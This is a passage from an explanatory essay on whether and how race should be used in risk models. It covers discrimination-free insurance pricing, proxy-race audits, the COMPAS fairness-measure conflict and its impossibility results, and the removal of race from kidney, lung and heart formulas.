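Postcode has no effect of its own here, so the correction rightly gives it no weight. But the resulting prediction of 10% for everyone is wrong for both postcodes (whose average risks are 13% and 7%) and both groups (15% and 5%). The average squared error rises from 16 to 25 squared percentage points. On average, group B pays less (10% instead of 11.8%) and group A pays more (10% instead of 8.2%), though members of group B who live in the mostly-A postcode also pay more.

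Competition can make the correction hard to sustain. If each claim costs £1,000, the corrected premium is £100 everywhere. A rival with race-blind prices can offer £70 in the mostly-A postcode and take those customers. The first insurer is left with customers who cost £130 on average and pay £100. The correction is therefore more practical as a rule for all insurers than as one company's policy.

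Corrected prices may also fail to cover claims even if nobody leaves. Suppose group B has extra risk only in the mostly-B postcode, and everyone in the other postcode has a risk of 5%. Average risk is then 9%, but the corrected prices are 10% and 5%, which average 7.5%. Lindholm and colleagues allow an insurer to fix this by replacing P(d) with other weights. Here, counting group B as 80% of customers instead of half would bring the average price back to 9%.

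Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, analyse a related remedy, in which an insurer merges price classes to make their racial composition more alike. They prove that the classes can only become so alike while everyone still pays a price that exactly matches their risk. In the example above, exact prices would require a 5% class made up entirely of group A and a 15% class made up entirely of group B, so any mixing makes some prices wrong. The price distortion needed to achieve the same result for each group also depends on how the groups are spread across the classes. It can differ greatly between two sets of classes whose racial compositions are equally alike by the paper's measure.

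Lindholm and colleagues say that their definition of "discrimination-free" covers only the inference of protected characteristics from other inputs, not fairness or disparate impact more broadly. If group B lives mainly in postcodes with more theft, its members will still pay more on average. The definition also assumes that μ(x, d) is correct, so it doesn't protect a group that the insurer has too little data about. When a law protects several characteristics, the insurer must remove the influence of all of them. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes doing this with a barycentre, a kind of average of several probability distributions.

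### Collecting race in order to ignore it

An institution that wants to remove the influence of race in these ways has to collect data on race and train the model on it. This is awkward if the institution has promised not to consider race, and may be impossible if it has no such data. US law, for example, generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages.

Some people object in principle that training a model on race is itself a use of race. Yang and Dobbie quote Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote that the process "explicitly discriminates" by group membership to spare people the effects of such discrimination. Yang and Dobbie answer that race helps set the model's weights but doesn't enter anyone's individual score, so two defendants with the same record get the same result. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model treats similar people differently,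 but it won't satisfy someone who objects to institutions holding racial data at all. Whether the law permits such training is a separate question.

Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs data on race for only some customers. It takes only permitted inputs and produces a separate price for each racial group the customer might belong to, and the insurer averages these prices using the same weights for everyone. During training, the network also learns to predict the race of customers who haven't stated it, so that it can still use their claims. On artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when race was known for everyone. When many customers had not stated their race, it was much more accurate than an approach that discarded them. But the network achieves this by learning to infer race from other facts, which the method is meant to prevent. The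 inference doesn't affect the final price, but a customer who declined to state their race might still object to it.

Another approach is to hide each individual's answer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with insurers that have only privatised data. A simple way to privatise data is to have a computer report each customer's true group with 75% probability and the other group with 25% probability. If 20% of customers belong to group B, about 35% of the reports will be B (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25). The insurer knows the error rate, so it can work back to 20% without knowing any customer's race for certain. However, the random errors make its estimates noisier, especially for small groups.

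A trusted third party could also hold the racial data and run the analysis without giving the insurer anyone's race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* recommends considering this approach for checking prices and notes that British government work has explored it.

### Using race only to check the finished model

A less ambitious option is to leave race out of both training and scoring and use it only to test how the finished model performs for each group. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues recommend this for models that predict which students will drop out. They argue that demographic predictors can reinforce bias, depend on crude categories and give schools little to act on, since a school can improve a student's attendance but not change the student's race. They think a student's English proficiency is a more useful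 predictor than the language spoken at home, because the school can teach English and the risk estimate will then change.

Evidence is mixed on whether demographic data make such models more accurate. Baker and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which including race substantially improved predictions of college grades. In two later studies by Renzhe Yu and colleagues, demographic data worsened predictions of grades and had no significant effect on predictions of dropout. Yu's models had many more inputs, which may explain the difference.

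Yu and colleagues nonetheless favour including these data. They argue that race-aware models can capture inequalities in society, and that leaving race out may amount to a "colorblind" ideology that helps to preserve those inequalities. This is a reason to take account of race, but a school can do that without using race as a predictor, by comparing its model's errors across racial groups. Among commercial systems, PowerSchool's dropout model has used demographic predictors, while Infinite Campus and BrightBytes have used such data only for checking.

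Checking a model may reveal reasons not to make the corrections described above. In North and South, the race-blind score is on average 3.2 points too high for group A and 3.2 points too low for group B. Averaging race out increases both errors to 5 points. Someone who wants scores to match each group's actual risk would therefore reject this correction and might add race to the model instead. Before running a check, an institution has to decide whether it is looking for inaccurate scores or for the influence of race, because a model can pass one test and fail the other.

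Some developers use data on race during training to weight errors for some groups more heavily, so that error rates come out more even. This approach falls between using race as a predictor and using it only to check the model afterwards. Baker and colleagues note that it is still uncommon in education.

### When the check relies on inferred race

An institution without racial data may have to check its model with race inferred from names and addresses. US regulators relied on inferred race in 2013 when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing of car loans, the first in a series of such cases. Republican staff on a congressional committee later called the method "junk science". Colorado and New York have since considered similar checks for insurers.

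*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tested how reliable such checks are, using 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then measured how much more each group would pay than White voters, first with stated race and then with race inferred from first name, surname and location. These are the gaps in dollars a month:

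| Group | Stated race | Inferred race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Stated race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

About 22% of the voters whom the method labelled Black were White, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as White. As expected, mislabelling alone shrinks every gap. Yet the measured gap for Black voters was 29% too large, or 31% after controlling for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

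The gap grew because the method's errors depend on where people live. It tends to label people as whichever group is common in their area. For every 100 Black voters that an area had above its expected share, the method counted about 122. In an extreme example, everyone pays $110 in one area and $100 in another. The two groups are the same size, and 60% of Black people and 20% of White people live in the more expensive area. Black people pay $106 on average and White people $102, a gap of $4. If the method labels everyone in the more expensive area Black and everyone else White, the measured gap becomes $10.

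Using probabilities instead of labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants have the same surname and live in the same area, and a lender approves 60 of the Black applicants and 80 of the White ones. The method gives each applicant a 50% chance of being Black, so each counts half towards each group. Both groups then appear to have an approval rate of 70%, and the gap disappears. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* shows that this kind of estimate is biased whenever race and the decision are related among people with the same surname and area, so an audit that relies on it can miss discrimination.

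The paper proposes using the decision itself to help estimate each applicant's race. Of the 60 refused applicants, 40 are Black, so a refused applicant has a 67% chance of being Black. An approved applicant has a 43% chance (60 of 140). Weighting applicants by these probabilities gives the true approval rates, which are 60% for Black applicants and 80% for the others. In tests on home loan and voter data, methods based on this idea estimated disparities more accurately than the standard method. But to learn how race relates to the lender's decisions, the auditor needs a sample of similar applicants whose race is known.

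## Which measures of fairness conflict, and what do they say about using race?

An institution that knows everyone's race can still get contradictory results when it checks a model for fairness, because fairness can be measured in several ways. In 2016, critics and defenders of a score that American courts use to predict reoffending disagreed about whether it was fair because they used different measures. Their dispute led to proofs that some common measures of fairness generally can't all be satisfied at once.

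### Four criteria

Most of the measures are versions of four criteria:

- *No use of protected traits.* Two people who match on everything except race get the same score and the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this "anti-classification".
- *Equal selection rates.* The decision-maker flags the same share of each group, for example by detaining 20% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants.
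- *Equal error rates.* The false positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate.
- *Within-group calibration.* In each group, the outcome occurs as often as the score says.

The ban on protected traits restricts a model's inputs, while the other three rules apply to its outputs. An outsider can check those three by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, without seeing how the model works.

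Calibration applies to scores, but decisions are often yes or no. The nearest equivalent for decisions is to require the same *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this "predictive parity". A calibrated score can fail this test. If most of the flagged people in one group are just above the threshold and most of those in the other are far above it, a smaller share of the first group's flagged members will have the outcome.

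Equal selection rates are the hardest of the four to defend as a general rule, because even a perfect forecast selects groups at different rates when their base rates differ. Chouldechova thinks they suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify in predicting crime. In hiring, people often check them with the "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. According to *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and it often flags the wrong practices.

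### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its questionnaire covers topics such as past arrests, work, housing and crime among friends and family, but not race. The news organisation ProPublica tested the tool in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see who faced a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

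| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
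| Reoffended, among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a medium or high rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended. Other researchers found that the ten scores were also about equally well calibrated for both groups.

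ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct numbers, but they measured different things. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had a bad rating, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with a bad rating reoffended. The small racial differences in Northpointe's figures don't support ProPublica's accusation, because Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than White defendants with the same rating. The ratings therefore slightly understated Black defendants' relative risk, at least if new charges measure crime equally well in both groups.

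The gap in false positives does not depend on the score threshold ProPublica chose. Some critics said that only people with the highest scores should count as high-risk, but Chouldechova found a significant gap at that threshold too. She also adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the severity of the charge, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before the adjustment and 1.7 times after.

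*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the base rates and predictive values in the table but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a gap like this is unavoidable when base rates differ and a rating has the same predictive value in each group. For each group, let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

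In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. For example, two groups of 1,000 people could both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, but base rates of 50% and 20%.

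| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions, the first of which is within-group calibration. The other two, which they call balance, require the same average score across groups among people who reoffend and, separately, among people who do not.

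The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. The average score for the whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can then hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. All three conditions can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Equal base rates allow this, for example if everyone gets the same score, but don't guarantee it.

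These results apply to any method of prediction, including a judge's own estimates. A perfect forecast satisfies both calibration and equal error rates whatever the base rates are, so those two measures conflict only because real forecasts make mistakes. Equal selection rates do conflict with accuracy wherever groups differ, but the results don't show that fairness always does. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, come close to saying that it does, because they think the field's measures all express the idea that groups should have similar outcomes.

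### When approximate equality is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains even when small differences are allowed. A score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the differences in a particular case, but Chouldechova's formula can be used to calculate them.

If the base rates in the table were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 11.3% and 10%, and most people would call the tool fair on both measures. Greater accuracy also helps. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, raising PPV to 0.9 and lowering FNR to 0.1 would give false positive rates of 10% and 2.5%. The first would still be four times the second, but the errors would affect far fewer people.

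In Broward County the base rates were further apart and the tool was much less accurate. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to match the two groups' false positive rates while keeping their predictive values equal. Matching the false positive rates is much easier if predictive values can differ. The next table applies her formula to ProPublica's data, holding both groups' false negative rates at 48%, the rate for White defendants. White defendants have a PPV of 59% and a false positive rate of 23%.

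| PPV for Black defendants | Difference from White defendants | False positive rate for Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0 points | 38% |
| 64% | 5 points | 31% |
| 69% | 10 points | 25% |
| 70% | 11 points | 23% |

Accepting a 5-point difference in predictive value could therefore halve the remaining gap in false positives. The formula only shows which combinations are arithmetically possible, and a particular tool may not be able to reach them. Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal predictive values may sometimes be the best option, and that a court could do this by using different thresholds for the two groups. But the court would then treat Black and White defendants with the same score differently.

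More recently, *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposed replacing calibration with a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's useful properties but is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. However, by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, a score that balances its errors under those conditions can't also be calibrated, so a judge could no longer take a score of 40% to mean a 40% risk in each group.

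### Unequal errors from a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness. In an invented example, everyone has a known 10% or 40% risk of reoffending, and a court detains people whose risk is above 25%. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk (released) | 800 | 500 |
| People with a 40% risk (detained) | 200 | 500 |
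| Detained, among those who would not reoffend | 120 of 840 (14%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Released, among those who would reoffend | 80 of 160 (50%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

The pattern resembles the one in COMPAS, even though the court knows everyone's risk exactly and applies the same standard to all. Error rates differ because they depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold, which economists call *infra-marginality*. To bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's, the court could release about 320 of the 500 people in group B with a 40% risk while detaining everyone in group A with the same risk. Or it could raise group A's false positive rate to 40% by detaining 240 people in that group who have only a 10% risk.

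Error rates can also improve without anyone being better off. If the police arrested another 1,000 members of group B for minor drug offences, all with a 10% risk, the court would release them and group B's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 18%. Making scores less accurate can have the same effect. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false positive rates for violent crime by making the scores distinguish less well between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants. This lowered the scores' AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

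They also estimated the separate thresholds needed to equalise these rates. If the best threshold for everyone is a 25% risk of violent crime, the court would have to detain White defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper's 2018 text swaps these two figures, as its subsequent argument shows.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. Black communities could also suffer, because people often commit violent crimes against someone they know, so the victims of Black defendants released under the higher threshold would often be Black.

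Calibration has a different weakness, because an institution can satisfy it while discriminating on purpose. Suppose a bank rejects applicants with a default risk above 15%. In a mostly Black postcode, half of the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. If the bank ignores income and credit history and uses only the postcode, it gives everyone there a score of 20% and rejects them all. The score is calibrated for both races as long as Black and White applicants in the same postcode default equally often. Yet half of the people rejected had a risk of only 5%, and the bank could have identified them from the information it ignored. An auditor could expose this by asking what information the bank left out, but not by checking calibration alone.

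Banning the use of protected traits as predictors can harm the people the ban is meant to protect. The COMPAS scores used in Broward County were calculated without sex or race. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would have been too harsh on women.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and then apply one threshold to everyone. This is a good starting point, but it depends on the recorded outcome being the right one and on mistakes doing about the same harm to everybody. They accept that neither is always true. For example, detention might harm one group's families more than another's, which could justify different thresholds. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most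 definitions of bias treat it as a departure from the decision-maker's own goal, such as a lender's profits. A lender could then count as unbiased while making a poor group poorer. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, within groups and between them.

### What the criteria imply for using race

The fairness criteria have different implications for using race, partly because an institution can use race to calculate the score, to set the threshold, or both.

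| Criterion | Race in the score | Race in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No use of protected traits | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Equal selection rates | Optional | Usually needed |
| Equal error rates | Optional | Usually needed |
| Within-group calibration | Needed if people who match on the other inputs differ in risk by race | Irrelevant |

When risks are distributed differently in two groups, a single threshold will usually produce different selection and error rates. Equalising these rates can therefore require an institution to treat people differently by race, even if its score is race-blind. Corbett-Davies and co-authors showed in earlier work that setting a separate threshold for each group equalises either selection rates or false positive rates with the smallest loss.

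Calibration is a reason to include race only when race adds information. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for Black and White defendants without using race. In the earlier screening example, the race-blind score was 10% for two groups whose risks were 5% and 15%, so only a score that used race could be calibrated for both.

That example also shows why no choice of inputs avoids the theorem. With the race-blind score, healthy people in both groups have an average score of 10%, and so do people with the disease. The score is balanced but not calibrated. Adding race makes it calibrated, but healthy people now score 5% in group A and 15% in group B, so the score is no longer balanced. At a threshold of 10%, the clinic screens every healthy person in group B and none in group A.

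Kleinberg and colleagues designed their theorem to cover models that use group membership as an input. Adding race to a model can change its scores, but not how often people in each group fall ill or reoffend, and the theorem depends on those rates. An added input can ease the conflict only by improving predictions, and race rarely makes them close to perfect.

### Which measures express fairness?

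If the measures can't all hold at once, perhaps fairness doesn't require all of them. Hedden (2021) argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

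Room A has 12 people whose coins are labeled 75% likely to land heads and 8 whose coins are labeled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin labeled above 50%. If the coins land heads as often as their labels say, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Selection rates also differ. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm violates all except calibration within groups.

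People in room B seem to have no grounds to complain of unfairness. The algorithm uses the best possible evidence and ignores the rooms, and it makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something else is wrong. He does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he accepts that race, unlike a room, is tied to a history of oppression and influences people's lives. If an algorithm had to use group membership to be calibrated, he would be inclined to allow it.

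One reply to Hedden's example is that it leaves out what makes real predictions troubling. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, distinguishes predictions based on data about the individual from predictions based on data about similar people. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on how other people with similar records behaved, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. This limits what Hedden's example can show, but his opponents still need a positive argument for equal error rates, because the single-threshold example shows that error rates can also differ when risks are estimated from groups.

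Other critics doubt that calibration deserves special status among fairness measures. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make a process unfairly biased, and he struggles to see why algorithms should be different.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the usual argument for calibration, which is that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever a person's race. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. Suppose that four equally large groups of people all have a score of 40%, and that they reoffend at these rates:

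| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| White | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The score is calibrated by race and by sex, but it is wrong for every combination of the two in the table. A Black woman learns little about her own risk from knowing that the score is right for Black people on average. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and the statistics don't determine which rate applies to that person. Calibration for every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it, because for any other predictor, one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Xiang and Raji note a related difficulty in the courts, where Black women often struggled to win discrimination cases unless they could show that Black people in general,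 or women in general, had suffered the same treatment.

Hu's argument shows that calibration by race does not guarantee each individual an accurate score, but it is a weaker reason to stop checking for calibration. If scores are too high for Black people as a whole, that is worth correcting, even though the corrected scores will still be wrong for some smaller groups. Hu thinks other group measures have the same problem, so her argument is not a defence of equal error rates.

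Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a limited defence of this kind. She argues that predictive value is about what to believe, whereas fairness is usually about how to act, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In her example, a mother finds a bat in the house, and a doctor gives her baby rabies shots although the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies. The doctor wouldn't do the same for an equally unlikely but harmless illness, because untreated rabies is fatal.

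Hellman compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, on ProPublica's figures. At first sight, this suggests that a wrongly harsh rating counts as a smaller problem when the defendant is Black. That would be like convicting Black defendants on weaker evidence than White ones, which most people would recognise as discrimination.

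Hellman accepts that this appearance is misleading. In the single-threshold example, the ratio is 0.3 for group A and 2 for group B, although the court applies the same standard to both. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. They show how differences in base rates affect people, which gives an institution a stronger duty to find out whether its data are biased and whether the differences come from past injustice. This is a reasonable use of the measure, but we can't settle either question from the ratio, because it would differ between the groups even if the data were perfect.

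Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction, which could involve using race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for White people than for Black people. Hellman suggests that a model given each person's race can use housing for the group in which it is informative and ignore it for the other. So although Hellman gives more weight to error rates than Hedden does, neither thinks that fairness always requires a race-blind model.

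Much of their disagreement is about what justifies treating one person worse than another. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race. If only a person's future crimes could justify detention, then people who would not reoffend should all have the same chance of going free, so false positive rates should be equal across races. If the evidence available at the time justifies detention instead, people with the same estimated risk should get the same treatment, and error rates may differ. A judge has only the evidence, which favours the second view. But on either view, detention harms a defendant who would not have reoffended just as much, and in Broward County such defendants were more likely to have a bad rating if they were Black.

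## What happens to medical risk scores when race is removed?

A high risk score harms a defendant, but it can help a patient get an earlier scan, a drug or closer follow-up. The effect of removing race from a medical formula depends on what doctors do with the result. Removing race from the kidney equation helped Black patients move up the transplant list, while removing it from one breast cancer model would leave more Black women with advanced tumours unflagged.

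*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces race correction in medicine to the spirometer, a device for measuring lung function that John Hutchinson invented in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Samuel Cartwright, an American plantation physician, used it to compare enslaved Black people with free White people. He found lung function about 20% lower in the enslaved group and took this as proof that Black people were biologically fit for slavery. Later researchers found similar gaps and also attributed them to biology, without checking for malnutrition, poor housing or lack of medical care. By the late twentieth century, formulas used in kidney, heart and childbirth care also included race. Efforts to remove it accelerated after 2020, when the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd drew attention to racial inequality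 in medicine.

### The kidney equation

Doctors assess kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Studies found that Black Americans had higher creatinine levels on average, and researchers assumed this was because they had more muscle. Two widely used equations therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates, by 1.159 in one and 1.210 in the other, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

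The 2009 version of the equation estimates the kidney function of a 50-year-old man with 3.7 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood at 18.0 if he is White and 20.8 (18.0 × 1.159) if he is Black. American patients can start earning waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, so the White man qualifies, while the Black man has to wait until his estimate before the race adjustment falls to 17.3. If kidney function declines by 3 points a year, a Black patient qualifies about eleven months after a White patient with the same blood tests.

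In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that these patients would have reached the transplant threshold sooner without the race multiplier. They also found that the common estimates of kidney function matched direct measurements poorly.

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the question, and a race-free equation followed in September 2021. Its developers refitted the equation without race rather than just deleting the multiplier, so the new estimates fall between the two old ones. The man in the example now gets 19.1 whatever his race, so being Black no longer keeps him from qualifying. But a White man of the same age whose old estimate was 19.5 now gets 20.7 and has to wait.

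Diagnoses shift in the same way. A kidney function estimate that stays below 60 is one of the main signs of chronic kidney disease. A 50-year-old Black man whose old estimate was 62 now gets 56, which can lead to a diagnosis. A White man whose old estimate was 58 now gets 61 and may lose his diagnosis.

The new equation is not clearly more accurate. When its developers compared it with direct measurements, its estimates were somewhat too low for Black people and somewhat too high for everyone else. Khor and colleagues cite research showing that removing race also makes the gap in kidney failure between Black and White patients look smaller than it is. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the debate as a "duel over accuracy", in which one side saw removing race as an unscientific concession and the other thought a yes-or-no question about race was unscientific.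 Defenders of the multiplier also warned that Black patients would get diagnoses and treatment they didn't need.

The best argument for removing race is that overestimating a patient's kidney function does more harm than underestimating it. Black Americans already have higher rates of kidney failure. An overestimate can delay a patient with failing kidneys from joining the transplant waiting list by a year, while an underestimate usually leads to seeing a specialist earlier.

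### What the change did to transplants

In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, required race-free estimates for all new registrations. This change did not help Black patients already on the list, so in 2023 the network told transplant centres to credit them with the waiting time they would have earned without the multiplier. In the following year, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction, according to the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus.

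HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the policy in 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then declined by 0.10 a month. The rate for other candidates showed no significant change at the start and then declined at the same pace, so the policy probably didn't cause the later decline among Black candidates.

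Correcting waiting times doesn't create more kidneys, so other patients must have waited a little longer unless surgeons began using organs they would otherwise have discarded. The extra waiting was spread over more than twice as many people and would be hard to detect. The credit also helps only people who reached the waiting list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that centres applied the policy unevenly and that some patients face other barriers to seeing a specialist early.

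Race also affected which kidneys surgeons accepted. A national index ranks donated kidneys by how likely they are to fail, and until 2024 it gave a worse rating to kidneys from Black donors. The network then removed the donor's race, along with hepatitis C status. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares the use of kidneys before and after:

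| Kidneys from Black donors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the worst rating band | 36% | 20% |
| Share used, worst band | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| Share used, next band | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Share used, all bands | 66.9% | 71.5% |

The share of kidneys used fell in both of these bands and in the two best bands, but rose overall. This is possible because many kidneys moved from the worst band, where surgeons reject most kidneys, to better bands, where they accept most. Use of kidneys from other donors also rose, from 70.1% to 72.1%, so the new ratings may not explain the whole increase. The comparison also doesn't show how long the additional kidneys will last, which the index is supposed to predict.

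### Lungs and hearts

Formulas for lung function used race to set the standard for a healthy person. Suppose a formula predicts a full breath of 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.5 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If each breathes out 3.0 litres, the White man has 75% of his predicted volume and the Black man has 86%, so a doctor is more likely to diagnose disease in the White man. In 2023 the main European and American lung societies endorsed formulas that average the standard across racial groups. With a shared standard of 3.75 litres, both men would have 80% of their predicted volume.

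This makes Black patients' lungs look worse on paper and White patients' lungs look better. Horsfall and colleagues collect projections of what would follow:

- Black adults' eligibility for payments for lung impairment would double, while White adults' eligibility would fall by a quarter.
- Black and Asian candidates would wait 4.3 days less for a lung transplant, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more.
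- More Black adults and fewer White adults would fail the lung test for jobs such as firefighting.
- Surgeons who read hypothetical cases referred 79% of Black patients for lung cancer surgery under the old formulas and 53% under the new ones.

The last result shows how a correction that helps in one setting can hurt in another. A low lung-function reading supports a claim for compensation, but it also suggests that a patient may not survive the loss of part of a lung. If the new reading is more accurate, some operations approved using the old one were too dangerous, but if it is too low, patients will miss surgery that could have cured them.

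The change in heart medicine was larger, but most of it had little to do with race. Since 2013 American doctors had used equations that differed for Black and White patients to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes dreading the on-screen question "Black, White, or other?" and welcomes new guidelines that drop it. The American Heart Association's replacement, PREVENT, leaves out race and includes kidney function.

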